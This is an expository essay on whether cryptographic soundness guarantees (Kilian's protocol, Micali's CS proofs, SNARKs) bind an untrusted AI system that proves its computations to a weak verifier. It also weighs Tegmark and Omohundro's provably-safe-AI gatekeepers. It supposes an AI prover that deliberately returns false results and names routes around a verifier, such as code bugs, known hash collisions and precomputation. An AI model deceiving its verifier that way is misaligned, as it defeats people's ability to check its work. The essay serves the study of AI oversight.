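# Do worst-case cryptographic adversary models already cover AI provers?

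## Provers, verifiers and what computational soundness means

In computer science, a proof system is a protocol in which one program, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The verifier usually has far less computing power than the prover, and it ends the exchange by accepting or rejecting. Theorists have studied these protocols since the mid-1980s, long before any AI system was capable enough to act as the prover.

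Suppose a small firm asks such an AI system, running on another company's hardware, to carry out an analysis of about a trillion steps. The system returns a number and a short file meant to prove that the number is correct. The firm has only a laptop, so it cannot repeat the analysis, and it cannot tell by looking whether the system did the work, made a mistake or gave a false answer on purpose. Cryptographers know how to make short proof files that a laptop can check, with the guarantee that no efficient algorithm can get a false statement accepted, except with tiny probability. A trained AI system is an efficient algorithm, so the guarantee appears to cover it already. Whether it does depends on the exact content of the guarantee, in which nearly every word has a technical meaning.

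### Two kinds of soundness

A proof system has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that if the statement is true, a prover that follows the protocol convinces the verifier. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with very small probability, whatever the prover does. Some chance of error remains because the verifier tosses coins during the exchange, and an unlucky run can let a false statement through.

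"Whatever the prover does" doesn't specify how much the prover is able to do, and the two ways of specifying this give two kinds of soundness. *The Hunting of the SNARK* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) puts both into one definition, where they differ by a single phrase. Below, V denotes the verifier and P* denotes a prover that may depart from the protocol in any way.

- Statistical soundness: for every P* and every false x of length n, Pr[V accepts x when talking to P*] is negligible in n.
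- Computational soundness: for every efficient P* and every false x of length n, Pr[V accepts x when talking to P*] is negligible in n.

Cryptographers call a protocol with only the second property an argument, and keep the word "proof", when they are being careful, for the first.

An algorithm, which may toss coins, is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with n. At n = 128, n³ steps is about 2.1 million steps, while 2ⁿ steps is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Doubling n multiplies the first number by eight and squares the second. In many constructions, "efficient" and "negligible" refer to a separate number k, the security parameter, instead of the length of the statement. The designer raises k to make cheating harder.

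A probability is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/nᶜ for every fixed power c. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. It is below 1/n¹⁰ from n = 59 onward, for example, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The function 1/n³ is not negligible. At n = 128 it is about one in 2.1 million, so a prover that can make 2.1 million attempts should expect about one success. Negligibility is paired with efficiency because an efficient prover can make only polynomially many attempts, and a negligible chance of success stays negligible over that many attempts.

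Under statistical soundness, a false statement has essentially no convincing proof. Under computational soundness, such proofs may exist, and the claim is only that nobody can find them. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali (2000) calls such systems "deliberately inconsistent" and writes that false proofs may exist but will "never" be found (the quotation marks around "never" are his).

### Why anyone accepts the weaker guarantee

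The main reason is length. Many statements that people want checked belong to the class NP, which means that a true statement has a witness, evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A factor is a witness that a large number is composite, and the full record of a program's steps is a witness that it returned a certain output. In the obvious proof system, the prover sends the witness and the verifier reads it. This doesn't help a laptop check a trillion-step computation, because reading the record takes about as long as running the program.

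A statistically sound protocol for NP statements in general can hardly improve on this. As Bitansky and colleagues explain, any non-trivial saving would mean that complexity classes theorists believe to be distinct are the same. Some narrower kinds of computation can be checked quickly even against an unlimited prover. Computational soundness removes the obstacle for NP in general, given a suitable hash function. The verifier's running time becomes a fixed polynomial in the security parameter, the length of the statement and log t, where t is the time it takes to check the witness directly. If t is a trillion steps, its base-2 logarithm is about 40, and doubling t raises the logarithm to about 41.

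Under the weaker guarantee, a polynomial-time verifier can also receive proofs of more theorems from a prover of limited power than from an all-powerful one. Micali explains this apparent paradox by treating the prover as both a possible ally and a possible enemy. When the prover's power has a known limit, the verifier can safely accept more from it.

### The first arguments

Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) introduced arguments in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* to achieve secrecy rather than short proofs. Their prover, Peggy, knows truth values that satisfy a logical formula, and she wants to convince the verifier, Vic, that she knows them without revealing anything about them. They first write the formula as a circuit. In each round, Peggy scrambles the truth tables of the circuit's gates and commits to every entry, fixing it in a form that Vic cannot read and she cannot change.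 Vic then asks her, at random, either to open every entry, so that he can check that she scrambled the tables properly, or to open one row of each table, so that he can check that the rows fit together and the circuit's output is 1. If Peggy has no satisfying values, she can meet at most one of these demands. Vic therefore catches her with probability at least one half in each round, and her chance of surviving k rounds is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million after twenty rounds.

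All of this depends on the commitments, which in the main result hold as long as Peggy cannot factor a large integer, or solve a comparable problem in number theory, while the protocol is running. If she could, she could open a commitment whichever way she liked, and Vic would accept a false claim. Micali's *Computationally-Sound Proofs*, an earlier version of his paper, describes this as an unconditional guarantee of secrecy paired with a conditional guarantee of correctness.

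The name came slightly later, when Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, proposed calling a protocol an argument if the verifier's faith in the claim "must ultimately rest on an assumption". They objected strongly to colleagues who were saying "pseudo-proof". They also noted that a cheating prover has to break the assumption during the exchange, so a method that needed a few months on a supercomputer would be of no real consequence. This protects the verifier only in live exchanges, because a prover that hands over a finished file can have worked on it for any length of time beforehand.

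### Kilian's protocol

These early arguments were longer than the witness they concealed. Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, also assumed a prover of limited power, and used that assumption to cut the communication to a small fraction of the witness's length. The description below omits his protocol's secrecy features because they do not matter here.

Its first ingredient is a way of writing proofs so that a reader can check them by sampling. A single wrong line among a million can invalidate an ordinary proof, and a reader who looks at twenty lines will almost certainly miss it. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a longer string, computed from the witness, that avoids this problem. The checker reads a small number of randomly chosen positions, and this number grows only with a power of the logarithm of the statement's length. If the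 statement is true and the prover wrote the string correctly, the checker accepts. If the statement is false, the checker rejects with probability at least one half, whatever string the prover wrote and however much computing power it had. After k independent repetitions, the chance of a wrong acceptance is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

Micali considers the two obvious ways of using such a string and finds that neither works. If the prover sends the whole string, the verifier has to receive something longer than the witness. If the prover keeps the string and answers questions about single positions, a dishonest prover need not have a string at all. It can always pass by waiting for each question and making up a suitable answer. The prover therefore has to commit to one particular string before it learns which positions the verifier will check, and the commitment has to be short.

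A hash function is an easily computed function that turns a long input into a short output of fixed length, say 256 bits. Two different inputs with the same output form a collision. Collisions must exist, since there are more long strings than short ones. A family of hash functions is collision-resistant if every efficient algorithm, given a function h chosen at random from the family, has only a negligible chance of finding a collision in h. Nobody has proved that any such family exists.

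A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after its inventor, commits to the long string by applying the hash function repeatedly. Its leaves are consecutive blocks of the string. Each neighbouring pair of blocks is hashed into one value, then each neighbouring pair of those values, and so on until a single value remains. This value, called the root, is the commitment to the whole string.

To open one leaf later, the prover sends the leaf together with the values beside the path from that leaf up to the root. For example, if the tree has eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, and the verifier asks for leaf 3, the prover sends leaf 3, leaf 2, the value above leaves 0 and 1, and the value above leaves 4 to 7. The verifier hashes leaves 2 and 3 together, hashes the result with the value above leaves 0 and 1, and then hashes that result with the value above leaves 4 to 7. If the final hash equals the root,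 the leaf passes. To show a different leaf 3 and still reach the same root, a prover must have two different inputs that hash to the same output somewhere along the path, which is a collision.

A string of 2³⁰ blocks of 256 bits fills about 34 gigabytes, but its root takes only 32 bytes. Opening one block takes 31 values, which total a little under a kilobyte.

With these pieces in hand, the protocol takes four messages.

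1. The verifier draws a hash function h at random and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover turns its witness into a PCP string, builds the hash tree over the string with h, and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses coins and sends the positions that it wants to see.
4. The prover opens those positions. The verifier recomputes every path, compares the results with the root, runs the PCP check on the opened bits, and accepts only if everything passes.

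The protocol's security depends on the order of the second and third messages. If the prover knew the positions before it sent the root, it could fill in a string that looks right only in those places and, according to Micali, cheat with certainty. Once the root is fixed, a prover with a false statement can either hope for lucky positions, which happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, or open some position to something other than what it committed to, which requires a collision. The protocol is therefore sound, because anyone who had an efficient prover that cheated noticeably more often than luck allows could use it to find collisions in h. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021) states that if the PCP has negligible soundness error, so does the argument that Kilian's method builds from it.

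Nobody runs the protocol in this form, because known PCPs require "astronomical" resources in practice (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024, *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments*). Practical systems of this family replace the PCP with an interactive version in which the prover writes several strings over several rounds and commits to each one as before. Kilian's original protocol is still a standard component in theoretical work. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026), for example, uses it to build a protocol in which a prover shows that it has set aside storage.

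### Micali's computationally sound proofs

Kilian's prover starts with a witness, but in the case of the firm and the AI system there is at first only a program to run. Micali took statements of the form "machine M, on input x, outputs y after t steps", which cover every computation that halts. The prover runs M, writes down the complete history of the run, and uses it as the witness, then proceeds as Kilian's prover does. Micali required proving to take time polynomially related to t, so that a prover able to do the computation can also prove that it did. He required verifying to take time polynomial in the length of the statement, in which t appears only as a binary number.

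He also removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover applies a hash function to its own root to compute which positions to open, a step now called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The proof is then a single string that anyone can check at any time. The short file that reached the firm's laptop is such a string.

Micali's formal definition treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that answers each new input with a fresh random value. Unusually, the definition limits a cheating prover only by the number of questions it puts to the oracle, not by the size of its program or the time it spends computing between questions. A prover that asks up to 2ᵃᵏ questions must have at most a 2⁻ᵇᵏ chance of getting a false statement accepted, where a and b are positive constants. This bound holds however clever the prover is. A real hash function has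 an internal structure that a clever attacker might exploit, so the result does not carry over to one without a further assumption.

Micali gives a sample calculation for real hash functions to show how much more work cheating can take than honest proving. He assumes that finding a collision among k-bit outputs takes about 2 to the power kᵈ steps, for some constant d between 0 and 1, and chooses k = (log t)^(2/d). The honest prover's work then grows only by a factor polynomial in k, while finding a collision takes 2 to the power (log t)² steps. For t = 2⁴⁰, slightly more than a trillion, that is 2¹⁶⁰⁰ steps. Micali remarks elsewhere in the paper that no prover in our universe can perform 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps while the human race exists.

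A classical proof convinces the verifier regardless of where it came from. A computationally sound proof may exist even for a false statement, so it is only as convincing as the belief that whatever produced it had limited resources. Micali imagines a walker on a beach who finds a computationally sound proof spelled out in grains of sand. He argues that the walker can still believe it if the parameters are so large that wind and waves, working as a computer for the age of the universe, would have been very unlikely to produce a proof of a false statement.

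Most modern descendants of this idea are called SNARKs, short for succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message. In the version Bitansky and colleagues define, however, the verifier or a trusted party first publishes a short reference string, and the prover may choose its statement after seeing the string.

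"Of knowledge" is a stronger requirement than soundness. It means that an efficient procedure can extract a witness from any efficient prover that convinces the verifier. Bitansky and colleagues explain why this is needed with the example of a client who keeps only the hash of a long database and asks a remote worker to compute something from the full data. A proof that some database exists with this hash and this result would not reassure the client much, because collisions exist and the proof might refer to a different database that nobody has ever seen. If the worker must know the database it used, collision resistance implies that it used the client's.

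### What "worst case" means

The definition of computational soundness begins with "for every efficient P* and every false x" and does not describe the attacker any further. It therefore covers provers that nobody has built or could think of, as well as provers designed to fool one particular verifier about one particular statement. A prover may be written with full knowledge of the verifier's program. Micali lets his cheating provers be deterministic because tossing coins would gain them nothing, since a lucky sequence of tosses can already be part of the program.

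Someone who tests a verifier's security with ten thousand attacks learns how it fares against those attacks, but then has to judge how closely a future attacker will resemble them. A soundness proof covers every efficient attacker if its assumptions are true, so it doesn't depend on that judgement. The same bound applies whether the prover cheats by design or makes an honest mistake.

The worst case is over what the prover does, while the soundness bound is an average over the verifier's random choices. A prover that could predict the verifier's coins would therefore fall outside the definition. In Kilian's protocol, the hash function is also drawn at random from a family, and collisions are assumed to be hard to find except possibly for a negligible share of draws.

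Which provers "every efficient prover" includes also depends on what counts as a computer. The usual security proof for Kilian's protocol runs the cheating prover, takes a snapshot of its internal state, and reruns it from the snapshot with different questions. This works for an ordinary program, but the state of a quantum computer cannot in general be copied, so the proof did not apply to quantum provers, even where the hash function itself might withstand them. According to Chiesa and colleagues, almost three decades passed before *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* proved the protocol secure against quantum provers. The new proof places a stronger requirement on the commitments and repairs the prover's state after each run instead of copying it.

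## The argument that an AI prover is already covered

The definition of computational soundness, applied to the AI system that sent the small firm its proof file, gives an argument with five premises.

1. The protocol's soundness theorem covers every efficient algorithm that might act as the prover.
2. A trained model is an efficient algorithm, and so is the larger system made up of the model, its tools and its scaffolding (the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and runs the code it writes).
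3. The AI system can influence the verifier only through the messages that the protocol allows.
4. The hardness assumptions in the theorem are true.
5. The firm's parameters and code are the ones that the theorem describes.

Therefore, the AI system cannot make the verifier accept a false statement, except with negligible probability.

The conclusion follows from the premises. For Kilian's protocol, the theorem is that if no efficient algorithm can find collisions, then no efficient prover can make the verifier accept a false statement with more than negligible probability. Premise 4 supplies the "if" part, and premise 2 makes the AI system one of the efficient provers. Premises 3 and 5 connect the theorem, which is about an exchange between two mathematical objects, to the firm's laptop and network connection. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Some premises are open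 to doubt, since "efficient" describes how running time grows and not how fast one machine is, nobody has proved the hardness assumptions, and real code contains bugs. But the only thing the argument assumes about AI systems is that they are programs with limited resources and no way to reach the verifier except through the protocol.

### What the definition leaves out

*Are PCPs Inherent in Efficient Arguments?* (Rothblum and Vadhan, 2009) defines the soundness of an argument with two functions, f and s. For every false statement of length n and every cheating prover of size at most f(n), the verifier accepts with probability at most s(n). The only property of the prover in this definition is its size, which is roughly the number of gates in a circuit that does the prover's work.

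The bound doesn't depend on the prover's intelligence. A more intelligent prover makes better use of its operations, but the bound already applies to whichever program of that size uses them best. The bound doesn't depend on motive either, so the firm doesn't have to find out whether the system is trying to deceive it.

Training is also missing from the definition, for a more technical reason. Rothblum and Vadhan allow the cheating prover to be non-uniform, so for each n it may contain any built-in information that fits within the size limit, however long that information took to compute. A model's weights are such information. They count towards the prover's size, but the months of computation that produced them do not count at all. The definition therefore allows any training on any data, including practice against a copy of the verifier. In Kilian's protocol, the only thing training cannot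 supply is a stock of collisions for the hash function that the verifier will draw, because the family contains far too many functions for the weights to hold a collision for more than a tiny share of them.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, explains why cryptographers don't specify the attacker's methods. He was answering Koblitz and Menezes, who had argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography. The adversary, he says, acts after the designer has finished and typically attacks in ways the designer did not foresee. He concludes that assumptions about the adversary's strategy make little sense, and that designers can justify only assumptions about its computational abilities. An AI model trained years after a protocol's publication fits this description of an adversary well.

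A human judge offers no comparable guarantee. Suppose the firm asks an expert to read the AI system's explanation and decide whether the result is right. To test her, the firm shows her 1,000 false explanations from today's systems, and she rejects them all. If future explanations come from the same source, the firm can be 95 percent confident that her error rate on them is below about 0.3 percent. As with any test against sample attacks, this figure does not carry over to next year's model, so the firm has to test her again for each new persuader. Each test is informative only if the persuader's explanations were as convincing as it could make them. Testing could hardly establish the error rates that cryptographers ask for, because confirming a rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ this way would take more than three trillion trials without an error. The judge's one advantage is that she can consider whether the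 analysis was a sensible one to run, whereas a proof system can only check a precisely stated claim.

### How a successful cheat becomes a collision

The word "every" in the soundness theorem comes from a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful cheating prover into a solver for a problem assumed to be hard. Rothblum and Vadhan describe it as a single algorithm S. Given access to any prover strategy that convinces the verifier of a false statement, S breaks the cryptographic tool the protocol relies on. In Kilian's protocol, S finds a collision in the hash function.

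A small false statement shows where the collision comes from. Three points A, B and C are each joined to the other two, and a prover claims that every point can be coloured black or white so that joined points differ. The claim is false, since two of the three points must share a colour. The prover commits to a table of three colours, one for each point, and the verifier then asks to see two of them. Whatever the table contains, at least one of the three possible questions reveals that the colouring is invalid.

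A prover that can choose its answers after receiving the question can pass every time. It can answer black and white when asked about A and B, then black and white again when asked about B and C, which changes B from white to black. If the prover had first committed to its table of colours with a hash tree, it would need a hash collision to open B in both colours.

In a PCP, the inconsistency is spread much more widely. Suppose the table has 2²⁰ entries, about a million, and each of the verifier's spot checks reads a few of them. If the statement is false, any fixed table fails at least half of the possible spot checks. The verifier makes 40 of them at random, so a fixed table passes them all with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in 1.1 trillion.

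Suppose an AI system, acting as the prover for a false statement, passes half the time. Any fixed table would pass far less often, so the system must be opening some entries in more than one way, depending on which questions it receives. A single run does not reveal this, because the system opens each entry only once. The reduction reveals it by rerunning the prover from a snapshot, which is called rewinding.

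1. Give the AI system a randomly drawn hash function, receive its root, and save a complete copy of its state at that moment.
2. Send it 40 random spot checks, and record every entry that it opens with a valid path to the root.
3. Restore the saved state and repeat step 2 with fresh spot checks, for 2²² runs in total, or about four million.
4. Restore the state once more, send a last set of fresh spot checks, and compare the entries it opens with the record.
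5. If an entry now has two valid openings with different values, follow both paths towards the root until two different inputs give the same output.

The recorded values form a table. If the last run opens only entries already in the table, with the same values, the AI system passes exactly when the table passes. The reduction fixed the table before it drew the last set of spot checks, so the table passes them with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

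The record might lack an entry that the last run opens. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues bound the chance of this in *On the Security of Succinct Interactive Arguments from Vector Commitments* (2024). If a run validly opens a particular entry with probability δ, the chance that N runs all miss it and the next run opens it is δ(1 − δ)ᴺ. This is at most 1/N, because a common entry is almost certainly on record already and a rare one is unlikely to turn up in the last run. Summing over a table with l entries gives at most l/N, which here is 2²⁰/2²², or one quarter.

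The AI system passes the last run with probability one half. Missing entries contribute at most one quarter to that probability, and a table that happens to pass contributes at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Conflicting openings must account for the rest, so the procedure finds a collision with probability just under one quarter. Rothblum and Vadhan count a family of hash functions as broken if an attacker, given several functions drawn at random, finds a collision in at least one of them with probability at least two thirds. Four attempts, each with a chance of just under one quarter, produce at least one collision about 68 percent of the time, which is above that threshold.

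The same reasoning gives a general bound. Chiesa and colleagues show that a cheating prover's chance of success is at most the sum of three terms:

- the chance that a fixed table passes;
- the chance that an attacker roughly l/ε times as large as the prover can open an entry in two ways;
- ε itself, a number that the analyst is free to choose.

In the example above, ε is one quarter. A smaller ε allows less cheating but requires more reruns, so the hash function must withstand a larger attacker. According to Chiesa and colleagues, Kilian gave only an informal analysis of his protocol's security, and a later detailed analysis by Barak and Goldreich applied only to PCPs with special properties. The 2024 proof works for any PCP. It also extends to the multi-round protocols that practical systems build on, where the number of reruns grows with the number of rounds.

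This proof is for live exchanges. For a finished file like the firm's, the general proof relies on a random oracle.

### Why nobody has to run the reduction

The firm cannot carry out these steps because it has no copy of the AI system's state, and the company that has one is unlikely to restart the system four million times at the firm's request. But the theorem doesn't require anyone to carry them out, because its proof is by contradiction. By premise 2, the AI system is an algorithm, so a procedure that runs it four million times and compares the answers is also an algorithm, though a longer one. If the AI system could cheat, this longer algorithm could find collisions. That would contradict premise 4, so the AI system cannot cheat.

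The reduction also doesn't require understanding how the AI system works. Chiesa and colleagues point out that their procedure needs only black-box access to the prover, meaning it sends messages and reads replies. It therefore works even if the prover has billions of uninterpretable weights. The state of any system on ordinary hardware can in principle be saved and restored, provided the copy includes its tools, stored notes and anything else that affects its answers.

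Rothblum and Vadhan describe a setting in which the verifier does run the reduction. They write out a prover's entire strategy as a fixed table, so the same question always gets the same reply. The verifier accepts only if the usual checks pass and the reduction fails to break the cryptography. If a strategy for proving a false statement passes the usual checks, the reduction succeeds, so the verifier rejects. The system is therefore sound even against an unlimited prover, without any hardness assumption. A verifier that can rewind the prover can detect conflicting openings, but the firm cannot rewind the AI system, so it has to assume that they are infeasible to produce.

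### A successful cheat is a cryptanalytic discovery

The theorem implies that an AI system that can regularly cheat within the protocol can be turned into a method for breaking the hash function. Suppose the hash function has 256-bit outputs, and each run of the AI system takes 2⁶⁰ steps. The best collision-finding method that works on any hash function needs about 2¹²⁸ evaluations for outputs of that length. Running the AI system 2²² times takes 2⁸² steps, about 70 trillion times fewer. Cryptographers would regard such a method as a major result, and its owner could demonstrate it by publishing a collision.

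This helps the firm because it replaces an obscure question with a familiar one. Few people have ever tried to fool this verifier, whereas cryptographers have studied collisions in hash functions for decades. Cryptographers rely on assumptions either way, but Goldreich argues that a simple assumption about a single hard task is much easier to evaluate than a complicated one about a whole protocol, such as assuming directly that the finished system is secure.

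The contrapositive does not mean that anyone would notice the cheating. The verifier sees each entry opened only once and the file looks valid, so the collision remains implicit in the AI system's behaviour unless somebody with access to its state looks for it. A cheat that gets around the protocol, for example by exploiting a bug in the verifier's code, involves no collision.

The force of the contrapositive also depends on how many times the reduction must rerun the prover, and it needs many more reruns if the prover rarely cheats successfully. Chiesa and colleagues work through an example in which the designer wants a prover of size 2⁶⁰, with a table of 2³⁰ entries, to succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Their reduction then produces a collision finder of size up to 2¹³⁴, and the hash function needs outputs of about 309 bits for the theorem to rule this out. If the analyst treats the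 hash function as a random oracle, about 160 bits are enough, because the prover's hash queries reveal its table and no rewinding is necessary. At 160 bits, the rewinding proof alone gives no useful bound for this prover, because the general method already finds collisions in about 2⁸⁰ steps and one that takes 2¹³⁴ steps would not be a discovery. The contrapositive therefore applies to rare cheating only if the outputs are long enough or the designer accepts the stronger random-oracle assumption.

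### Tegmark and Omohundro's broader claim

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend the argument from single computations to advanced AI. They propose that sensitive machines, such as data-centre chips, DNA synthesisers and drones, should operate only when they receive a machine-checkable proof that the requested action is safe. An untrusted AI system may write both the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Their main reason is that a system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", however intelligent it becomes. The checker can validate a proof whether or not the system that wrote it is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend.

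Checking a proof also takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People, by contrast, are vulnerable to persuasion, bribery and blackmail, which is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro do not want small groups of humans to be able to cause catastrophic damage. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given a few months later, Tegmark (2023) says he means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that it is provable "in the weak sense of persuading some judge".

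Tegmark has since focused on having AI systems write formally verified programs. The summary of a second talk, Tegmark (2025), also called *Provably Safe AI*, gives success rates of 82 percent in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. These are the rates at which the AI system produces a program with a valid proof. A failed attempt wastes time but does not get past the checker, so a low rate makes the system less useful without making it less sound.

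Tegmark and Omohundro mostly have in mind formal proofs in the classical sense. If the axioms are sound, a false statement has no such proof, so premise 4 is unnecessary, but the checker has to read every step. With a succinct argument, the checker avoids this work, but the guarantee is only that the AI system cannot find a false proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would use both kinds of guarantee, since their safety hardware would also check cryptographic signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, and the security of signatures always depends on the limits of a forger's computing power.

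The difference between what exists and what anyone can find weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that provable safety is the *only* path to controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in all models has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI system may well find that way. Kilian's protocol shows that the last step does not follow automatically. The property "this verifier never accepts a false statement" has no proof, because it is untrue. Exchanges that would make the verifier accept a false statement exist, but if the hash function is collision-resistant, no efficient algorithm can produce one with more than negligible probability. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend theoretical cryptography as a model for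 thinking about superintelligent adversaries, and much of that field depends on this difference.

### The replies

Most of the criticism has concerned the step from theorems to the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of a closely related research programme, names two critiques as the most substantive. The first, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic model of the world accurate enough for a proof about the model to guarantee what happens in reality. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but the verification did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent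 of the total failure risk of Mars missions, which leaves about 80 percent that such verification does not address.

He thinks proving that a DNA sequence is harmless is even further out of reach. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even if someone proved that a certain synthesiser could not make harmful DNA, a buyer would still have to establish that the proof applied to the machine they had.

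The other critique is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and describes himself as in favour of formal verification. He objects that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that after proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He supports using AI systems to write verified software, but expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks, so the risks from machine-learning systems would remain. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses strict mathematical definitions and finds a fundamental tension between a system's being safe, being trusted and matching human capabilities, although it leaves open that looser definitions could still be useful.

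The defenders concede part of this. Omohundro agrees that directly verifying models like today's is unlikely to be practical, and says this is why he and his co-authors concentrate on "gatekeepers" that sit between a neural network and its actions. Like the verifier in a proof system, a gatekeeper checks the network's output without needing to understand the network. Martinez Suñé replies to Dickson that the Guaranteed Safe AI programme does not depend on a failure rate of zero, since a safety specification can itself set limits on the probability of harm. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay complains that he attacks an impossibly ambitious version of the DNA proposal, when a synthesiser could simply be unable to make certain known pathogens. That narrower property is much easier to specify. But Dickson's reading has a basis in the 2023 paper, which also describes hypothetical AI systems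 that would produce biochemical designs only if they are "provably safe for humans".

The five-premise argument takes only one claim from Tegmark and Omohundro, that a prover cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker, and none of these objections gives a prover a way to do that. The firm's claim, that a certain program returns a certain number on a certain input, is entirely about symbols and not about the machine that did the work, so Dickson's worry about matching a proof to a physical machine does not arise on the prover's side. It does apply to the firm's own laptop, which has to run the verifier correctly. Dickson's other objections would apply in full if the firm wanted a proof that the number was a good forecast, or that acting on it would do no harm.

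## Where the definition stops short of a real AI prover

Premise 2 calls a trained model an efficient algorithm, but "efficient" describes how running time grows with input size, and the firm is dealing with one finite machine and a hash function of one fixed output length. That hash function is probably a single published one, whereas Kilian's verifier draws one at random from a family. The theorem also assumes a prover that can only send messages. Any of these differences could make the theorem irrelevant to the firm's laptop.

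### One machine at one size

An attack on a hash function runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of the output length n is at least as large as its number of steps at every n. Suppose an AI system needs 2²⁰⁰ steps to attack a hash function with 256-bit outputs. If 256 is the only output length, the attack counts as polynomial-time, because 256²⁵ = 2²⁰⁰. Some power of 256 is at least as large as any finite number of steps, so at a single length every program that halts meets the definition.

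The word "negligible" has the same limitation, because a negligible probability only has to be small once n is large enough. For example, a cheating probability that is 1 for every n up to 1,000 and 2⁻ⁿ after that is negligible. A protocol with this error would satisfy the definition of soundness but be useless at n = 256.

The asymptotic definition can count an impractical attack as a break and exclude a practical one. The general method for finding collisions takes about 2 to the power n/2 steps, or 2¹²⁸ at n = 256. An attack that takes n²⁰ steps would count as a break because it is polynomial, but at n = 256 it takes 2¹⁶⁰ steps, far more than the general method. An attack that takes 2 to the power n/8 steps is exponential, so it doesn't count, even though at n = 256 it takes about four billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

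Cryptographers avoid this problem by making finite claims. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker that takes at most t steps succeeds with probability above ε. For the firm, the claim might be that no prover taking at most 2¹⁰⁰ steps can get a false statement accepted with probability above 2⁻⁴⁰. The claim doesn't cover a prover that takes more steps, so t has to be set high. A processor running four billion steps a second needs about nine years for 2⁶⁰ steps, but a data centre running 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about one second.

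The firm can choose t without knowing how the AI system works, because hardware and electricity limit how much any system can compute. Bernstein and Lange (2013) estimated in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that standard technology could perform about 2⁸⁷ bit operations a year on the 65 megawatts reported for a new US intelligence data centre. At a million times that rate, 2¹²⁸ operations would still take about two million years.

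A finite claim about a protocol usually combines a definition, a theorem and a conjecture. Bernstein and Lange illustrate this with AES-CBC-MAC, which uses the standard cipher AES to detect changes to a message. The conjecture is that an attacker limited to 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ outputs of the cipher cannot distinguish AES from a random permutation with an advantage above 2⁻²¹. If the conjecture holds, the theorem limits the same attacker's chance of breaking AES-CBC-MAC to 2⁻²⁰. If the theorem leaves a constant factor in the running time unspecified, as many do, it implies nothing about particular numbers until someone works out the constant.

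Kilian's protocol already has a theorem with explicit numbers, the one that led to hash outputs of about 309 bits, so the firm only has to restate its argument for this protocol. Other protocols may need more work. Bernstein and Lange went through the proceedings of Crypto 2012, a leading cryptography conference, and found only five papers that claimed to prove concrete security bounds. Most of the other papers on provable security had purely asymptotic results.

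The model's weights store the results of training, but a count of the steps taken during an attack leaves training out. The course notes *Non Uniform Computation* describe a real case in which attackers did heavy precomputation on one fixed setting of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a common way of agreeing on a secret key, and could then break individual exchanges quickly. The firm should therefore count the training run as part of t, or make sure the protocol makes its random choices after training.

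### A collision that exists but that nobody knows

Practical systems often use one published hash function, such as SHA-256. At least two 257-bit strings must collide, because there are twice as many such strings as possible outputs. A program that contains both strings and prints them needs about 65 bytes for the strings, finishes almost immediately and succeeds every time. Such a program exists, although nobody knows how to write it. So the claim that no efficient algorithm finds a collision in SHA-256 is false. The finite version is also false for any t large enough to print two short strings.

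The five-premise argument therefore fails as it stands, since premise 4 is false for SHA-256 before anyone has attacked anything.

In *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, Rogaway (2007) argues that when people call a fixed hash function collision-resistant, they mean that no efficient collision-finding algorithm is "known to man". He concedes that such a statement seems to lie outside mathematics, so he leaves collision resistance undefined and changes the theorems that use it. A conventional theorem states that if an efficient attack on a protocol exists, then an efficient collision finder exists, which is true of SHA-256 whether or not the protocol is secure. Rogaway's version gives an explicit procedure for turning the attack into a collision, so anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision.

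One of Rogaway's examples is a signature scheme that hashes a message and then signs the hash. Suppose a forger obtains signatures on messages of its choice and produces a valid signature on a new message. If the new message has the same hash as one of the earlier messages, the two messages are a collision. If it doesn't, the forger has signed a new hash value and so broken the underlying signature scheme. Rogaway writes out a procedure for each case and shows that their chances of success add up to at least the forger's. If the forger succeeds half the time, then at least one of the procedures breaks its target, either the hash function or the underlying scheme, at least a quarter of the time.

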